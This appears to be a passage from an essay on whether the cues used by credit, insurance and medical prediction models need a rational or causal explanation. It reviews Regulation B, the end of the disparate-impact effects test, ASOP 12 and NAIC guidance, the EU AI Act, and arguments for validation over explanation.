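Regulation B has a statistical test for whether a scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". To pass, a lender must build the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The test doesn't require the lender to explain why any cue predicts creditworthiness.

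In testimony from 2010, the Federal Reserve explained that lenders may not score race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, but may score age if their system passes the statistical test. Even then, applicants aged 62 or over must do at least as well as younger ones. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* points out that a system that ignores age need not pass the test. Regulation B therefore doesn't require statistical proof before a lender scores a cue such as the age of an applicant's car.

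For a few kinds of data, the regulation forbids lenders from using group statistics. They must judge the reliability of someone's part-time wages, alimony or pension from that person's own circumstances. Even if part-time jobs end sooner on average, a lender may not discount an applicant's wages for that reason. This rule addresses a complaint many people made in Kiviat's survey, that statistics lump together people who differ.

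### The end of the effects test

For almost fifty years, Regulation B's "effects test" also provided an indirect check on odd cues. A lender could break the law through *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if no one intended it. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no alternative would reasonably have met that need equally well with less harm.

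Suppose a credit model that uses the age of the applicant's car is 73% accurate, and rejects 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of everyone else. A second model ignores the car and is equally accurate, but rejects 24% of that group and 20% of everyone else. Under the effects test, the lender would have had trouble defending the first model. Such alternatives may be common, since Rudin and colleagues found that equally accurate credit models can rely on very different cues.

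The CFPB abolished the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Under the bureau's reading of the federal credit law, using a neutral cue is now illegal only if the cue is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender intends to favour or disadvantage people because of it. The lender in the example could keep the first model unless it had chosen the age of the car for that purpose.

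The bureau mainly argues that the statute's wording does not cover disparate impact. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the statute on an employment case in which the Supreme Court had recognised disparate impact, and that courts and regulators had read it that way ever since. It also reports a federal lawsuit to strike down the rule. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders that they may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other home-related loans, so someone refused a car loan would have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the bureau's reading.

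The effects test never required a cue to make sense. A lender could keep a baffling cue if nothing else worked as well, but might have to give up a familiar one, such as income, if a less harmful substitute existed.

### Insurance

US actuaries, who help insurers set premiums, follow a professional standard called ASOP 12, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005). It requires them to choose characteristics related to expected outcomes. A correlation is enough to show this, so it is "not necessary for the actuary to establish a cause and effect relationship". Prices count as fair if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost.

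Under this standard, an insurer could charge customers more for having a letter in their house number, provided that those customers cost more to insure and no law forbade it. The letter would also meet the standard's objectivity requirement, because anyone can verify it and customers can't easily manipulate it.

One reason for such permissiveness is *adverse selection*, which occurs when customers use what they know about their own risk in a way that costs the insurer money. The board's example is nineteenth-century societies that failed after selling life insurance at rates that ignored age. For the Dutch surcharge, suppose again that one customer in ten has a letter in the house number, and that each of them really costs €105 more to insure. An insurer that ignores the letter charges everyone €10.50 extra. If a competitor uses the letter, customers without one can save €10.50 by switching.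 The first insurer is left with the customers who have letters, and loses €94.50 on each. An insurer may therefore be unable to drop an odd cue unless its competitors drop it too.

In September 2023 the board approved a draft revision of *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* that would also require actuaries to have a "rational explanation" that the relationship between the characteristic and the risk is "not obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". They would still not have to demonstrate a cause, and those who lack clear evidence of a consistent relationship could use their professional judgment. The comment period ended in May 2024. According to the Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), a task force was still working on the revision in 2025, and the board's list of *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still included it in June 2026, so actuaries still work under the 2005 wording.

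### What counts as a rational explanation

The phrase "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary" had already appeared in *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), guidance for officials who review the prices of car and home insurance. It comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the chief insurance regulators of the US states. The paper defines a rational explanation as a plausible account of how a cue is connected with real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to losses. A consumer or other educated layperson should be able to understand the explanation easily, but it "does not require strict proof of causality".

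Reviewers should obtain such an account for the cues in a pricing plan, unless the insurer has already shown the connection. The account should include a "rational relationship to cost", and the model's results should point in the expected direction. The requirement on direction resembles the constraints that Pazzani and colleagues placed on their dementia rules. Under these rules, the points for length of residence in the 1980 credit-scoring system would have required an explanation.

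A characteristic can legitimately affect a price in a surprising direction. In one of NAIC's examples, a characteristic on its own is associated with costs 30% below the base level, but the insurer's model raises the price by 25% for it. This can happen if people with the characteristic tend to be safer in other ways that the model also takes into account. NAIC suggests that reviewers question a reversal of this size rather than reject it automatically.

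NAIC wants a rational explanation for two reasons: to make the regulator more confident that a correlation is not spurious, temporary or confined to the insurer's data, and to help the regulator defend an approved price to a consumer, a legislator or the media. A false but convincing story would serve only the second purpose, and could do harm by making a reviewer less inclined to ask for a test on newer claims. NAIC recommends asking for such tests and for the insurer's plans to replace cues that become obsolete.

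The paper is guidance and does not change any state's law. It also leaves some of the hardest questions for later, including how much weight regulators should give to causation as opposed to correlation. NAIC has since extended the guidance to other kinds of model, including models built from many decision trees in *Appendix B-Trees* (2022). Training slides from NAIC (2024) cover models that draw a curve for each cue, like the one in which Caruana and colleagues found that asthma lowered the risk of death. Reviewers should ask of each curve, "Does the shape match the rational explanation?" That check would have flagged the asthma curve even in a model that only forecast costs, for which the curve was right. The insurer would then have had to explain that intensive care accounted for the lower risk.

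Regulators sometimes object to a proxy because a better measurement is available. Task force papers from NAIC (2024) describe pricing by an area's rate of dog ownership as inappropriate, because only some households have dogs and an insurer can find out which ones do. This objection would apply even if the area's rate predicted claims reliably for years.

Insurers resisted the guidance while NAIC was drafting it. *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, published in March 2020 by the insurers' association NAMIC, quotes a draft that told regulators to ask for a "basic, causal understanding" of how cues relate to risk. NAMIC answered that "correlation, not causation, is the cornerstone of actuarial justification". It argued that courts judge a cue by its predictive accuracy, that nobody can draw a clear line between causal and non-causal cues, and that any bans on particular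 cues should come from legislatures.

The adopted paper does not require strict proof of causality, which answers part of the objection. NAMIC's point about legislatures is strongest when everyone agrees that a cue is predictive and the dispute is over whether using it is fair. It is weaker when the regulator doubts that the cue is predictive, because checking this is an ordinary part of reviewing prices.

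In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services adopted a circular letter on insurers' use of AI and outside consumer data in pricing and in deciding whom to insure (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024, *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*). The department expects insurers to demonstrate the actuarial validity of their data and systems and to analyse them for unfair and unlawful discrimination (Mayer Brown, 2024, *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance*). It also calls for the relationship between cue and risk to be rational as well as statistically significant. A New York insurer that used the letter in a house number as a cue would therefore need both claims data and some explanation of what that letter indicates about the housing.

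### Credit scores in car insurance

People may still object to a predictive cue after hearing a rational explanation for its use. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat studied how US policymakers reacted when car insurers began to set prices by credit scores, an early and controversial use of algorithmic prediction on consumers. According to the sociology website The Society Pages, policymakers objected when the results clashed with their ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because the practice was mysterious or confusing.

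Consistent with this account, policymakers tried to add exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", so that insurers would not penalise someone whose credit had suffered after the death of a spouse or child. A low score after a bereavement may predict claims just as well as a low score after reckless spending. If it does, the exception makes prices less accurate to avoid charging people for misfortune. Neither a statistical test nor an explanation of why credit scores predict claims could show whether that is worth doing.

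### Medicine and the EU's AI Act

A 2016 US statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so nearly all the X-ray and retinal models described earlier fall outside the exemption. Their developers generally have to satisfy the agency that the product is safe and effective for its intended use.

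This arrangement suits imperceptible signals fairly well, because the case for using them has to rest on evidence that they work. The exemption is easier to criticise, because people who can review a reason may still fail to recognise that it is bad, as the clinicians in Jabbour's study often did even when shown a heat map.

The EU's AI Act does not require a causal link either. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can disregard or override the output, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III.

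Articles 10 and 15 guard mainly against shortcuts, and a stable proxy could satisfy both. Whether the house-number letter may be used depends largely on the word "relevant", which can be read in two ways. The letter qualifies if relevant data are data that help to predict the outcome, but a regulator might exclude it if relevant data must have some sensible connection with the outcome.

### Validation before explanation

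The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should care more about whether a system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors have long used treatments, such as aspirin, without knowing how they worked. Ghassemi and colleagues similarly recommended thorough validation in 2021, because they considered existing explanation methods too unreliable to justify individual decisions.

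A stable proxy does well under this approach, but so does a shortcut unless the test includes conditions in which it stops being predictive. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model did worse in Indiana, but a model that detected chest tubes could have passed the test at every hospital.

Validation is also better than a good story at removing patterns that arose by chance. NAIC warns of *data dredging*, in which analysts run many statistical tests and keep only the significant results. Suppose that an insurer tests 1,000 cues, of which 20 really predict claims. The test detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly passes 5% of the others, so 16 real cues and 49 chance ones get through. Suppose also that people can think of a convincing explanation for 90% of the real cues and 40% of the chance ones, and that a second test on new claims has the same error rates as the first. On average, this leaves:

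| Checks | Real cues | Chance cues | Share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First test only** | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| **First test and an explanation** | 14.4 | 19.6 | 58% |
| **Two tests** | 12.8 | 2.5 | 16% |
| **Two tests and an explanation** | 11.5 | 1.0 | 8% |

Requiring an explanation helps, but most of the cues that pass are still worthless. If people could invent an explanation for 80% of the chance cues, the requirement would hardly help. Requiring an explanation as well as two tests halves the share of chance cues, but the insurer also loses about one real cue in ten.

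The calculation leaves out shortcuts, which are not chance patterns and will pass any number of tests on records gathered in the same way. Asking why a cue works may then be the only way to find the right test. For example, someone who wondered how a model was recognising collapsed lungs might think of the chest tubes used to treat them, and test the model on patients without tubes.

### Readable models, plausible accounts and records

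In 2019 Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use interpretable ones for serious decisions. An interpretable model shows the cues it uses, but not which are stable proxies and which are shortcuts. Doctors could recognise the problem with the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. A reader without such knowledge might delete a useful proxy just as confidently. Rudin's proposal therefore works best where experts know the subject well and a readable model loses little accuracy.

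The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued in 2017 that when the state acts against someone, officials should have a plausible account of why the facts point to that person, as well as an accurate prediction. Suppose a program picks houses for the police to search, partly based on a letter in the house number, and the police find drugs in 80% of them. The program would be right more often than many human hunches, but the letter has no apparent connection to what the people in the house have done. Requiring a plausible account would stop the search even if the letter's correlation with drugs never changed.

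This demand is a weak way to find errors, because a shortcut passes if it has a plausible story behind it. It is more convincing as a limit on power, because people can dispute an account of their own conduct but can hardly dispute a correlation in other people's records. Someone who objects to a car insurer's reasons, however, can at least ask another company for a price.

Selbst and Barocas think a rule should be justified by how the model was built as well as by the model itself. They argue that intuition can identify obviously good or bad rules, but that machine learning is most valuable for finding "true patterns that exceed human imagination", which look strange. They therefore want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they considered and rejected and the constraints they worked under. When intuition can't settle whether a rule is acceptable, a record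 of "due care and thoughtfulness" can sometimes justify using it.

Such a record for the house-number letter might show that the insurer had tried to use building type directly, could not get reliable data on it, and checked every year that the letter still predicted claims. For the pneumonia model, a description of the training data would have shown that most of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, so a reader could have suspected a shortcut before anyone drew a heat map. But records depend on the people who write them, and a developer can carefully document a bad decision, so an outside reviewer would still need to rerun the important tests.

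How much explanation to demand also depends on who would be worse off if the cue were rejected. Suppose a model finds a sign of heart disease in retinal photographs that nobody can describe, and it keeps working at new hospitals. If doctors refused to use it, some patients would go without treatment they needed. A life insurer might have trouble using it under the draft of ASOP 12, which rules out "obscure" relationships. If no insurer were allowed to use it, healthier customers would pay somewhat more and sicker ones somewhat less, and the public could reasonably decide to accept that.
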